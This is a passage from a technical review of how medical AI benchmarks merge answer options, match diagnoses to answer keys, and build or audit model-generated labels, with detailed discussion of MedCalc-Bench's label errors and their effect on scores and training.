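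This happens because near-equivalence, unlike exact equivalence, is not transitive. A can be close to B, and B close to C, while A and C are far apart. For example, someone who accepts a difference of 10 mg between doses would merge 20 with 30, 30 with 40 and 40 with 50, and end up treating 20 mg and 50 mg as one option.

Long lists make chains more likely. A NOHARM case with the median number of options, 179, has 15,931 possible pairs. If the original options were split evenly among its roughly 42 final options, fewer than 300 pairs would be true matches. A method that wrongly matched 1% of the remaining pairs would add more than 150 false matches, enough to chain much of the list together. A pairwise test that is 99% accurate may therefore not be accurate enough. In Wu and colleagues' study, a physician grouped the options with models and reviewed them by hand, so this calculation does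 not estimate the study's error rate.

Builders can prevent chains by requiring every member of a group to match every other member. *Synthetic Hospital* by Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) uses such a rule to combine examination questions into 1,268 fictional patients, each built from several questions. The questions for one patient must describe people of the same sex and similar age, with a limit of seven years for middle-aged patients. Questions about men aged 46, 52 and 58 could form a chain, since each step is six years, but the first and last are 12 years apart. Park and colleagues compare each new question with all those already in the group, so these three could not become one patient. They are less strict about diagnoses and require a new question to share one with only a single member of the group. This makes sense for a patient whose illnesses change over time, but it would allow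 chains if used to merge options.

Comparing every pair of options does not determine which group an ambiguous option belongs in. "CT of the abdomen" could be merged with either of two more specific scans, and the choice may depend on which one the program processes first. It is better to keep it as a separate, broader term and have physicians decide how much credit it deserves.

### Similarity thresholds and an exclusion list

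Embedding similarity replaces the reviewer's judgment with a similarity score. An embedding model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space, and phrases with related meanings point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree and is 1 when they are identical. The builder sets a threshold and merges every pair of phrases that scores above it. The method takes little compute, gives repeatable results, and works on lists too long for a prompt.

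A high threshold does not prevent chains. If A and B have a similarity of s, and so do B and C, the similarity of A and C can be as low as

2s² − 1

With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, two phrases that each match a third can have a similarity to each other as low as 0.62. In a chain of four such matches, the similarity between the first and last phrases could be below zero. Real phrases will seldom be this far apart, but the threshold guarantees a minimum similarity only for the pairs that the program compared.

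Embeddings also have trouble with small differences in wording that matter medically. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) describe this problem and a partial remedy in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*. Their dataset had 1,473 chest X-ray reports listing 14,049 findings, and they wanted to merge findings that a report mentioned twice, such as "lung base opacity" and "opacity in the basal segment of the lung". They turned each finding into a phrase with its location and other attributes, compared the phrases with an embedding model for clinical language, and set the threshold for merging at 0.9.

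They warn that even at that threshold, the method can merge a new consolidation in the left lower lobe with one in the right lower lobe. (A consolidation is an area of lung filled with fluid or other material.) The two phrases differ only in the word "left" or "right".

Rabaey and colleagues therefore wrote an exclusion list, which they call a blacklist. Two findings merge only if their similarity is above 0.9 and no entry on the list applies to them. Many entries separate positions, such as left and right, upper and lower, or anterior and posterior. Others separate parts of the chest, such as the linings of the heart and the lungs, and others separate disease processes, such as an effusion (fluid around the lung) from a pneumothorax (air around the lung), or a mass from a consolidation.

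A radiologist can read the list in a few minutes and suggest additions, which is impossible with the numbers inside an embedding model. But the list prevents only the confusions its writers anticipated, and simple text rules can also block correct merges. For example, a rule that separates "anterior" from "lateral" could keep apart two descriptions of the same finding in both lungs if the program doesn't check for whole words, because "bilateral" contains "lateral".

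An exclusion list for treatment options would need different entries, which should separate "start" from "stop", "with contrast" from "without contrast", and "daily" from "weekly". There are too many doses to list pair by pair, but a program could send any two medication orders whose numbers differ to a physician instead of merging them. This would leave some harmless duplicates, such as 1 g and 1,000 mg, unless the program converted the units first.

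### Mapping options to medical terminologies

A medical terminology gives each concept a code and lists the phrases that express it. SNOMED CT covers clinical concepts such as diagnoses, findings and procedures. ICD-10-CM is the American coding system for diagnoses, and LOINC covers laboratory tests and other measurements. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) connects many such vocabularies by grouping terms with the same meaning under one concept. Benchmark builders can map every answer option to a code and merge the options that share a code. This rules out chains, because two options either have the same code or do not. The mapping also gives other researchers a record they can check.

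However, merging answers by code requires assigning the right codes first. Park and colleagues used the language model Kimi 2.5 to extract 53,746 mentions of diagnoses from examination questions and suggest an ICD-10-CM code for each. A program then checked the suggestions against the official table of 97,584 codes and merged mentions that shared a code.

| How the program resolved the code | Share of mentions |
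|---|---|
| Accepted the model's suggestion as a valid code | 83.2% |
| Found an exact match for the diagnosis name | 0.2% |
| Found an approximate match for the name | 4.3% |
| Kept an unvalidated suggestion and flagged it | 7.3% |
| Left the mention without a code | 5.0% |

The check in the first row confirms that a code exists and is specific enough for billing, but not that it fits the diagnosis. If the model suggested a real code for the wrong disease, the program would accept it and could merge the mention with an unrelated diagnosis. In the last row, mentions without a code merge only if their names are identical apart from capitalization, so two wordings of the same uncoded diagnosis remain separate.

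Park and colleagues were stricter with SNOMED CT. They discarded the codes that the model suggested and matched the names themselves, first exactly, then through the ICD-10-CM codes for diagnoses, then by close spelling. They matched the remaining names with an embedding model, accepting the nearest concept if the similarity was at least 0.70 for diagnoses or 0.65 for findings. Mapping to a terminology can therefore end up depending on a similarity threshold, just as merging by similarity does. Of the distinct names, 88.0% of diagnoses and 97.5% of findings received a SNOMED CT code. These figures measure coverage, so some of the codes could still be wrong.

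Coverage also varies with the terminology. Only 28.9% of the laboratory findings received a LOINC code, mostly because LOINC codes measurements and the other findings were interpretations of them, such as "anion-gap metabolic acidosis". Treatment plans are likely to be even harder to code. "Prednisone 20 mg daily for five days" combines a drug, a dose, a frequency and a duration. Coding only the drug would merge this order with every other prednisone order, including harmful ones.

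The level of detail matters for diagnoses too. Synthetic Hospital compares diagnoses by the first three characters of their ICD-10-CM codes, so it ignores errors in the later characters. One of its patients has a hyperosmolar crisis (E11.01), a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Uncomplicated type 2 diabetes is E11.9, so under the three-character rule alone, an answer that mentioned only the patient's long-standing diabetes would match the entry for the emergency. Comparing full codes would prevent this, but it would also reject answers that were right apart from a minor detail.

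Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, used UMLS to stop rewordings from counting as new answers. One of their five tests uses 302 published hospital cases. A model lists up to seven possible diagnoses for a case, looks up their UMLS concepts and repeats the exercise several times. The score is the share of the reference concepts that it has found after all its attempts:

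coverage = (distinct reference concepts found in any attempt) / (reference concepts for the case)

If a model answers "heart attack" one time and "myocardial infarction" the next, and assigns both to the same concept, it gets credit only once.

By this measure, variety in wording is an unreliable guide to variety in content. For each of the five tests, which also included tasks such as designing molecules and repairing software, Le Bronnec and Yokota compared the five model settings with the most varied outputs to the five with the best coverage. Only 11 of the 25 picks matched overall, although four of five matched on diagnosis. Even on diagnosis, telling models to avoid repeating their earlier answers reduced coverage of the reference diagnoses in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of 7.9% over all eight. A long list of differently worded options may therefore contain fewer useful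 ones than it seems to, even if the builder asked for variety.

Le Bronnec and Yokota acknowledge that their fixed mappings discard some distinctions that could matter in practice. The reference list may also omit a plausible diagnosis, and a model that proposes it gets no credit.

Benchmark builders can also make their own synonym lists. *ClinicalMC* by Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a benchmark of 1,275 Chinese and 5,804 English patient records, uses one to score examinations and diagnoses. Models with different training data may use different names for the same test, so the researchers had the largest model from each of ten families write a list independently. They merged the ten lists with synonyms from an existing medical collection, and three clinicians refined the result.

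Using ten model families makes the list less likely to favour one developer's vocabulary, and clinicians need to review each synonym only once, however many answers the benchmark later scores. But combining lists can link terms that no single list linked. If one model pairs "chest CT" with "chest imaging" and another pairs "chest imaging" with "chest X-ray", the combined list may treat a CT scan and an X-ray as the same examination unless a clinician separates them. A general list also applies the same synonyms to every patient. Hou and colleagues could reasonably list a chest X-ray and a portable chest X-ray as synonyms, but they would then give both answers equal credit for the patient who cannot leave intensive care.

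## Summarising clinical text and matching answers to the key

Many medical questions call for free-text answers, with no list of options to merge. A patient who asks about a new antidepressant needs a few paragraphs of explanation, and a doctor's reference answer may be just as long. To score such answers automatically, researchers reduce the reference answer to short statements that a model can check one at a time. If the answer is a diagnosis, they need a rule for deciding when two differently worded diagnoses are the same. Both steps discard detail, and what researchers discard can change a model's score.

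### Splitting a reference answer into statements

K-QA, a benchmark from 2024, has 1,212 questions that patients asked on K Health, an online clinical service that uses AI. Medical experts wrote full answers to 201 of them. In *OLAPH*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024) describe how a panel of six physicians turned those answers into a key. The panel gave GPT-4 a few worked examples and had it split each answer into two kinds of statement. An answer needs the "must have" statements to be medically accurate, such as the conditions that make a drug unsafe. The "nice to have" statements are useful but optional, such as another illness the drug can treat. The physicians then added or removed statements where they saw fit. The final key has an average of 4.4 must-have and 3.5 nice-to-have statements per answer.

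K-QA scores a model's answer with two measures:

comprehensiveness = (must-have statements the answer entails) / (all must-have statements)

hallucination = (statements of either kind the answer contradicts) / (all statements)

An answer entails a statement if anyone who accepts the answer must also accept the statement. The hallucination measure counts only contradictions of statements in the key. If a model invents a drug interaction that no statement mentions, its hallucination score stays at zero.

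The physicians changed only 6.86% of GPT-4's statements, or roughly 110 of about 1,600. GPT-4 therefore seems to have split the answers well, but the error rate could be higher than the edit rate. A physician will probably notice a false statement, but it is harder to notice that a true-sounding one has lost a qualification from the original.

### Losing a condition or a degree of certainty

Suppose a patient asks about a rash. The physician replies that it is probably viral and that the patient can treat it at home, but that they should go to an emergency department if their neck becomes stiff, which can be a sign of meningitis. A careless summary might reduce this to "the rash is viral" and "the patient can treat it at home". Suppose also that one model repeats the physician's advice in full, while another tells the patient that the rash is definitely viral and that they should stay at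 home.

| Statements in the key | Careful answer | Overconfident answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably viral"; "treat at home, but seek emergency care for a stiff neck" | 2 of 2 | 0 or 1 of 2 |
| "Viral"; "treat at home" | 0 to 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The overconfident answer gets at most one point against the full statements, and only if the judge accepts "definitely viral" as covering "probably viral". It gets full marks against the shortened statements, where the careful answer can at best tie. A strict judge could give the careful answer nothing there, because "probably viral" does not entail "viral" and advice with an exception does not entail advice without one.

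An example from Jeong and colleagues shows a milder loss. GPT-4's long answer about the antidepressant Lexapro listed reduced interest in sex and easy bruising among the drug's serious effects. The corresponding nice-to-have statement groups both with nausea as "potential side effects". A model that told a patient not to worry about easy bruising would not contradict that statement, so it would not be penalised.

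Jeong and colleagues extended the method to three other collections of patients' questions and to the K-QA questions that had no expert answer. Their combined benchmark, MedLFQA, has 4,948 questions, and GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the statements for about 80% of them. They argued that if the answers were accurate, the statements probably would be too, since physicians had left 93% of GPT-4's statements in K-QA unchanged. Three medical experts compared GPT-4's answers with the expert-written ones in K-QA and judged that GPT-4's had better reasoning and fewer important omissions.

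However, GPT-4's answers to the remaining K-QA questions produced an average of only 2.4 must-have and 2.0 nice-to-have statements, a little over half as many as in the original set, even though the answers were slightly longer than the experts'. Physicians may have added some of the extra statements in the original set. Each statement counts for more in a shorter list. Missing one of 2.4 must-have statements lowers comprehensiveness by about 42 percentage points, compared with 23 points for one of 4.4.

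The researchers also needed a judge to decide what each answer entailed. To save money, they replaced GPT-3.5 with BioBERT, a much smaller biomedical model, and trained it on general sentence pairs labelled for entailment. A judge trained on everyday sentences may miss medical implications. For example, it may not recognise that a drug in the same class as Lexapro can cause similar withdrawal symptoms.

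### Three rules for matching diagnoses

A diagnosis is usually short enough to match without splitting it, but entailment still matters. "Severe postpartum endometritis with sepsis" entails "endometritis" (inflammation of the lining of the uterus) because every patient with the first has the second, but "endometritis" does not entail the longer diagnosis. Matching rules differ largely in whether they require entailment in both directions or only one.

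In *Second Opinion Matters*, Kumthekar, Tilley and colleagues (2025) used 500 synthetic patients, each with a list of reference diagnoses, to test a system that combines several models. GPT-4.1 compared each model's list with the reference list under a strict rule, renaming a diagnosis only if the match was clear and direct, as between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". They instructed it to keep the original name when it was unsure or when two diagnoses merely belonged to the same general category.

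Under this rule, a near match that GPT-4.1 does not accept counts against the tested model twice, once as a wrong diagnosis and once as a missed one. If a model and the key each list five diagnoses and three match, the F1 score is 0.6. Accepting one more match raises it to 0.8. The strict rule may partly explain why no system in the main comparison scored above 0.33.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied how a clinician's opinion changes a model's diagnosis in 61 published hospital cases. GPT-5.1 classified each final diagnosis as the correct one, one of two wrong alternatives, or something else. Its prompt said to treat diagnoses as equal if they described the same core disease and differed only in details such as severity, site, side of the body or complications. A category did not match its subtype, so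 "metastatic cancer" did not match "metastatic small-cell lung cancer".

A matching rule that ignores severity and site is reasonable when the wrong alternatives are different diseases. It would be dangerous for scoring treatment, because it treats a collapsed left lung and a collapsed right lung as the same diagnosis.

*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) uses the most lenient of the three rules. Seven physicians read 360 medical conversations and gave three diagnoses for each, which the researchers compared with diagnoses from language models. Two diagnoses matched if one was a more specific form of the other. Synonyms and misspellings also counted as matches, as did a laboratory finding that indicated the disease.

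Applying the wording of each prompt to two pairs of diagnoses gives three different scores:

| Rule | Key: endometritis; answer: severe postpartum endometritis with sepsis | Key: small-cell lung cancer; answer: lung cancer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumthekar and colleagues: clear, direct match only | Probably no match | No match | 0 of 2 |
| Lopez and colleagues: ignore severity and site, separate category from subtype | Match | No match | 1 of 2 |
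| Kopanichuk and colleagues: either may specify the other | Match | Match | 2 of 2 |

The first result is uncertain because the prompt does not cover severity or complications, but GPT-4.1 should keep the original name in doubtful cases. The same two answers could therefore score 0%, 50% or 100%.

The two looser rules also don't take into account whether the answer or the key is more specific. If the key were "severe postpartum endometritis with sepsis" and a model answered "endometritis", the answer would count as a match under both rules, although the model had missed a life-threatening complication. Requiring the answer to entail the key would fix this, but a model that wrongly added sepsis would then get full credit. Partial credit, which NOHARM's scoring judge can give, is probably better for such cases.

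### When the rule changes within a study

Lopez and colleagues used a different prompt to check whether the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in a model's list. The prompt allows a broader category if it would still be useful to a doctor. "Lung cancer" passes for small-cell lung cancer, but "infection" is too vague to pass for tuberculosis. The prompt is stricter about causes. If the key names a clotting disorder due to a viper bite, an answer that names only the disorder fails.

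Each prompt makes sense for its purpose, but together they can produce inconsistent scores. A model could get credit for listing "lung cancer", choose it as its final diagnosis, and then lose credit because the second prompt separates categories from subtypes.

A clinician checked the study's judges and found an F1 score of at least 0.97 for each. This suggests that GPT-5.1 follows its instructions reliably, but whether "lung cancer" should count depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Small-cell lung cancer often needs different treatment from other lung cancers, so a benchmark of treatment decisions should probably require the subtype, while a benchmark of referrals might not need to.

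Kopanichuk and colleagues report 98% accuracy on 1,469 pairs of diagnoses labelled by physicians. They achieved this with a trained program that combined the yes-or-no answers of five language models with diagnosis codes, embedding similarity and spelling comparisons, so the figure does not measure how well a single model applies the prompt. Accuracy was also high partly because few pairs matched. The program's precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.90 imply that only about 11% did, so always answering "no match" would have been right about 89% of the time. Kappa works out at about 0.9, which is still very good. The researchers chose the five models by their performance on the same test pairs, so the result may be slightly too favourable.

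One of their examples of a match is also hard to defend: pelvic inflammatory disease and interstitial cystitis. The first is an infection of the reproductive organs, the second is a bladder condition, and neither is a more specific form of the other.

The lenient rule distorts scores less in this study than it would in most benchmarks, because Kopanichuk and colleagues divide a model's agreement with the physicians by the physicians' agreement with each other, and looser matching raises both numbers. But the rule still rewards vague answers. A model that answered "infection" would match every physician who named a particular infection, while a physician who named the wrong infection would match few colleagues.

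### Clinicians' checks of matches and model-built keys

In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) had clinicians check both the matching and the key. Their benchmark contains 2,697 questions that patients sent to an online medical service. A model first reduced each question to the patient's demographics, symptoms and test results. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 then proposed diagnoses from this summary, and a diagnosis entered the key if at least two of the three agreed on it.

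The key for each question lists up to ten plausible diagnoses. Two subsets of this list, usually of one to three diagnoses each, contain the highly likely diagnoses and the safety-critical ones that a doctor should consider urgently. Plausibility is the share of a model's diagnoses that match the plausible list, and coverage is the share of a subset that the model names. Both scores depend on GPT-4.1-mini to match the model's wording to the key's.

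To check the matching, Li and colleagues had GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini label pairs of diagnoses as a match or no match, and two clinicians reviewed a sample. The clinicians usually agreed with match labels, especially when both models had given one. They agreed less often with no-match labels, and described many of those pairs as close or vague matches. The models therefore seldom accepted an unrelated diagnosis but often rejected a nearly equivalent one.

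This caution lowers both plausibility and coverage, and may do so more for some models than for others. If two models identify the same emergency but only one uses the key's wording, that one is more likely to get the credit. Coverage was much lower than plausibility for every model tested, and missed matches may account for some of the gap.

For the second check, the two clinicians independently edited the key for 50 questions, removing diagnoses that did not belong and adding any that were missing.

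| Set of diagnoses | Questions where both clinicians removed something | Questions where both clinicians added something |
|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 4 of 50 (8%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Plausible | 3 of 50 (6%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Safety-critical | 1 of 50 (2%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The three models were much better at avoiding wrong diagnoses than at finding all the right ones. The gap is widest in the safety-critical set, where omissions matter most. Both clinicians found that set incomplete for 20% of the questions, but the sample had only 50 questions, so the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 33%. If the sample was representative, both would find the set incomplete for between 300 and 890 of the benchmark's questions, though they might not name the same missing diagnosis.

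The clinicians almost never agreed on what was missing. Both added diagnoses to ten of the safety-critical sets, but they added the same diagnosis only once, and they never made the same addition to the other sets. Counting an error whenever either clinician made a change raised the error rates substantially. Li and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the questions, which are often too vague for even an expert to know which diagnoses belong. That seems plausible, and if so, a third clinician might well have produced another list instead of resolving the disagreement.

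An omission in the key affects scores differently from a missed match. If the key leaves out a dangerous diagnosis, a model loses no points for overlooking it, so the benchmark does not test for that danger. If the plausible set also leaves it out, naming the diagnosis lowers the model's plausibility score.

### Paraphrases that model judges rejected

Model judges were also too strict in a study that compared whole questions. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical models change their answers when a question is reworded. A fair test required rewordings that kept the original meaning. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each of 200 medical questions, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones.

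Three smaller models then tested whether each version entailed the original and the original entailed it. This catches changes that embedding similarity can miss, such as the difference between "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain". A version was kept if at least two models found entailment in both directions, which left 1,776 of the 2,000.

Two judges, GPT-5.2 and the medical model MedLLaMA3, reviewed the remaining versions. They were instructed to reject any version that changed the clinical meaning, including severity, timing, side of the body, negation and degree of certainty. They rejected 23 versions. A clinician reviewed all 1,776 versions without seeing the judges' decisions, then looked again at the 23 rejections, reinstating 8 and confirming the other 15.

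About a third of the judges' rejections were therefore mistaken, while the clinician found no fault with any version the judges had accepted. The judges and the clinician agreed on 99.5% of the versions. Kappa was lower, about 0.79, because rejections were rare. These results come from one clinician and only 23 rejections, and the clinician did not review the 224 versions that had failed the entailment test.

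Strict judging suited this study. If a judge accepts a rewording that alters a fact, a model that correctly changes its answer will look unstable, whereas a mistaken rejection only removes one of many rewordings. When a judge matches answers to the key, however, a mistaken rejection denies credit to a correct answer. A prompt that works well for screening paraphrases could therefore be too strict for scoring diagnoses.

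The mistaken rejections were easy to correct because a clinician had only 23 rejections to reread. Diagnosis matching produces far more rejections because most pairs of diagnoses are different. Running two judges, as Li and colleagues did, could help clinicians choose which pairs to read first. They could start with the pairs on which the judges disagree, then sample those that both rejected to estimate how many close matches remain among them.

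## Errors in answer keys made with GPT-4

Clinicians who check an answer key made with a model usually see only a sample of it. Ye and colleagues had a newer model recompute every label in the MedCalc-Bench test set, then sent some of the most disputed cases to physicians. They concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were likely wrong or impossible to compute. GPT-4 had extracted the facts behind many of these labels, but some errors came from other steps.

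### How MedCalc-Bench got its labels

For *MedCalc-Bench*, Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) chose 55 calculators that the medical website MDCalc lists as popular. Of these, 36 apply an equation and 19 add up points, as CURB-65 does for pneumonia. The researchers also collected more than 180,000 public patient notes, mostly from published case reports.

GPT-3.5 searched each note for 32 common measurements and facts, then checked whether the patient met the conditions for using a given calculator. GPT-4 extracted the remaining values. The researchers kept a note if it contained every number the calculator needed and at least half of all its required values. Medical professionals checked and corrected the extractions, and a script for each calculator computed the label from the values.

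The first search could produce serious errors. A sample output that Khandekar and colleagues published lists a patient's bilirubin, a substance measured in the blood, as 0.34 centimetres, which was the thickness of his gallbladder wall. It also lists his pulse of 110 as a blood pressure of 110. This step mainly served to shortlist notes, so such mistakes would not necessarily carry over into a label.

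The researchers did not use GPT-4 for every test case. They found no usable notes for 21 calculators, so they generated notes from templates for 10 and had clinicians write them for the other 11. At 20 notes per calculator, these make up 420 test cases, or 40% of the total.

### Three kinds of error

Some errors began when GPT-4 extracted the wrong value. One case concerns a 58-year-old man whose blood had become dangerously acidic. The question asks for his albumin-corrected anion gap, which helps doctors find the cause. The calculation needs the level of albumin, a blood protein, but the note does not give it. GPT-4 recorded his haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, as albumin. The standard formulas reproduce the resulting label:

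anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate = 136 − 101 − 5 = 30

corrected gap = 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75

An albumin level of 17.1 is physiologically impossible, yet the label of −2.75 passed the original human review. The label also hides the patient's most important abnormality, since the uncorrected gap of 30 is clearly high. A model that correctly reported the albumin level as missing would be marked wrong.

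The scripts caused a second kind of error. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one value twice, which made the score too high. People wrote these scripts, so a better extraction model would not have prevented the error.

In the third kind of error, the question did not suit the patient. High blood sugar dilutes the sodium in the blood, and doctors sometimes correct a sodium reading for this effect. One question asks for that correction for a woman whose blood sugar was dangerously low, at 33 mg/dL. Her reading needed no correction, but the script lowered it from 141 to 139.392. Because MedCalc-Bench accepts numerical answers within 5% of such a label, a model would get credit for copying 141 from the note but not for rejecting the question. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping such cases and changing the label to "not available", so that the benchmark rewards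 models for recognising them.

### The audit in three phases

In the first phase, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each label together with the note, the extracted values and the calculation, and could search the web for the correct scoring rules. The researchers ran it five times on every label and counted a label as a likely error only if at least four runs rejected it. This process flagged 279 labels, or 26.6%. A physician chose seven of these from his own specialty and agreed with the model's criticism of all seven.

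The flagged labels covered 40 calculators, but only 34 calculators in total used extracted notes, so at least six of the 40 relied on notes from templates or clinicians. For those six or more, faulty scripts or unsuitable questions are more likely causes.

In the second phase, Gemini received only the note and the question, not the original label. It could search the web, run code and answer "unknown". The researchers accepted a new label if four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close.

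| Result of recomputing | Test labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New label close to the original | 601 | 57.4% |
| New label more than 5% away | 220 | 21.0% |
| New label "unknown" | 66 | 6.3% |
| No agreed new label | 160 | 15.3% |

The second and third rows total 286 labels, or 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues consider this a likely underestimate because it excludes the 160 cases that Gemini could not resolve, where the original labels may be especially unreliable. The two phases produced similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but both used Gemini. If it consistently misapplied a scoring rule, running it again would not reveal the mistake.

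In the third phase, three physicians recomputed 50 of the disputed cases, generally without seeing either label. The new labels agreed with the physicians' answers in 37 cases (74%) and the original labels in 10 (20%). The 95% confidence intervals are 60% to 84% and 11% to 33%, so the new labels were clearly better on these cases.

### What the 50 cases can show

The researchers ranked cases by how far the two labels differed, treating "unknown" as the greatest possible disagreement, and drew the 50 from this list. The sample is therefore useful for judging which key to trust when the two conflict, but it cannot give an error rate for the whole benchmark. It includes none of the 601 cases on which the keys agreed.

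The sample also suggests that the share of wrong labels could be below 27%. If the original labels were right in 20% of all 286 disputed cases, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The share could be lower if the original labels did better on milder disagreements, or higher if many of the 160 unsettled labels were wrong. An estimate of around a quarter seems reasonable.

The definition of agreement was also generous for some scores. For whole-number scores below 20, a difference of one point counted as agreement. CURB-65 scores of 1 and 2 would therefore count as agreeing, although the choice between treating a patient at home and in hospital can depend on that point.

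Only one physician reviewed each case, and the physicians' comments show why a second might have reached a different answer. Many notes describe several weeks of illness, and the question does not specify which day to score. Scoring rules also change. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to an equivalent dose of morphine. Under older American guidance, 70 mg of methadone a day was equivalent to 840 mg of morphine, but the current conversion gives 329 mg. Some states still use the older rule, so both answers are defensible.

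The corrected key is also largely model-made. Physicians recomputed only 50 of its 887 labels, and Gemini's labels differed from theirs in 13 of those cases. The researchers replaced those 13 labels and revised similar ones where they found that Gemini had made a systematic mistake, but the other 837 labels still depend mainly on Gemini.

### How the wrong labels changed scores

Ye and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026 on the 887 cases with new labels. Against the original labels, the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4%. The same answers scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected key.

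A more accurate model could hardly have scored higher against the original key than the four models tested. The original and corrected keys differ on 286 of the 887 cases, so a model that matched every corrected label would score only about 68% against the original key. All four models already scored close to that, and the best slightly exceeded it, presumably because it matched the original label on some disputed cases.

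The improvement may be somewhat overstated. Gemini made the corrected labels using web search and code, and the tested models had the same tools. If Gemini and a tested model misread the same web page in the same way, the corrected key would count their shared mistake as a right answer. Leaving out the 160 unsettled cases probably raised the scores too, though it did so under both keys.

### Training on wrong labels

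Developers also use benchmark labels to train models. To measure how the choice of labels affects the trained model, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 cases. The only difference was that one copy learned from the original labels and the other from Gemini's.

During training, the model writes eight answers to a question, and each answer earns a reward, mostly for matching the label. Answers with above-average rewards then become more likely, and the others less likely.

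Before training, both copies scored 28% on the 50 physician-labelled cases. Late in training, the copy that learned from the new labels averaged 51.9%, while the other averaged 38.4%.

| Test | New labels | Original labels | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physician-labelled cases | 51.9% | 38.4% | 13.5 |
| 887 cases with corrected labels | 71.4% | 62.6% | 8.7 |
| MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench | 63.0–79.2% | 61.6–78.2% | about 1 on average |

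The first result comes closest to measuring clinical accuracy, but 13.5 points on 50 cases is only about seven cases. These were also the cases on which the choice of labels should matter most. The second result has a larger sample, but Gemini produced both the training labels and most of the test labels, so some of the 8.7 points may come from training the model to match Gemini's labeling patterns. The small differences on other tests suggest that the wrong labels mostly harmed performance on the task they were used for.

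The damage was also smaller than might be expected from the number of changed labels, possibly because of the training method. If none of the eight answers matches a wrong label, none earns the reward for correctness, and the model learns little from that question. A wrong label does more harm when one of the answers matches it. For example, if one of the eight attempts at the anion gap question also mistook haemoglobin for albumin, training would make that mistake more likely.

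### What later versions corrected

The first corrections came from outside the original team. In *From Scores to Steps* (2025), researchers reviewed the test set and had a clinician check every questionable item. They removed 108 faulty or outdated cases, about 10% of the test set, and kept 940. They treated the remaining labels as valid without recomputing them, and Ye and colleagues later flagged a much larger share.

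The original benchmark's creators began publishing revised versions in November 2025, followed by MedCalc-Bench Verified in December. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test cases and annotations. Its release notes mention repaired calculators and the replacement of unsuitable notes, but do not explain how the new labels were chosen.

MedCalc-Bench Verified still contained errors in 2026. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, reviewed the code for all 55 calculators with help from several language models and reported more than 20 errors. For example, because "liver disease" was misspelled, patients who had it did not receive the points for it in their scores.

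Krohn-Grimberghe then tested models on the 1,100 cases in the Verified test set, giving them the calculator's rules. GLM-4.6V failed 198 cases, and the stronger GPT-5.2-Thinking solved 140 of these. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of the remaining 58 to faulty labels or grading. In ten of the 19, the code for APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care, omitted points for chronic illness.

Nineteen cases are less than 2% of the test set, so Verified appears much better than the original. But the true number could be higher, because this search covered only cases that both models had failed and would have missed any wrong label that either model matched.

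One of the proposed repairs is also debatable. Krohn-Grimberghe changed the CURB-65 threshold for urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, from above 19 mg/dL to above 20. The score's original threshold is 7 mmol/L of urea, equivalent to 19.6 mg/dL of urea nitrogen. A patient at exactly 20 should therefore get the point, but would not under the new rule.

Scores now depend heavily on the version of the test set. Ye and colleagues measured 62.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original and 80.5% on version 1.2. The versions contain different cases, so wrong labels may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic had reported 54.4% at its healthcare launch, which suggests it used the original. Some researchers had switched to the corrected release by October 2026. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses it as the main benchmark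 and compares results only within one fixed version.

### Diagnoses inferred from symptoms

Newer models make labelling errors too. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni et al., 2026) studies whether a model trained on 378,035 clinical notes would reveal patients' sensitive diagnoses, such as HIV or depression. GPT-5 produced the reference labels by reading the patients' records and deciding who had each diagnosis. It also judged whether notes written by the trained model disclosed a diagnosis.

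One of the researchers checked 300 of GPT-5's judgments on the generated notes without seeing its answers. They agreed on 85%, with a kappa of 0.72, but GPT-5 found diagnoses too often. The researcher rejected 19 of its 51 positive judgments and found no diagnosis that it had missed. Symptoms were the only evidence for 18 of the positive judgments, and 15 of those were wrong.

The researchers therefore reviewed every positive label that was based on symptoms alone. They reversed 118 of 186 such reference labels (63%) and 890 of 1,084 judgments on generated notes (82%). The 63% applies only to the most doubtful reference labels. The 118 reversals affected about 5% of all reference labels, which covered six groups of 400 patients. The researchers also changed 24 labels from negative to positive, but those errors came from duplicated records after software failures.

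The two sets of reversals have partly different causes. When GPT-5 judged the generated notes, it was told to count a patient's symptoms as evidence of the diagnosis, so many of the 890 errors may be due to the prompt. For the reference labels, it was told to mark a diagnosis only if the records stated or very clearly implied it, so the 118 reversals are better evidence that the model itself inferred too much.

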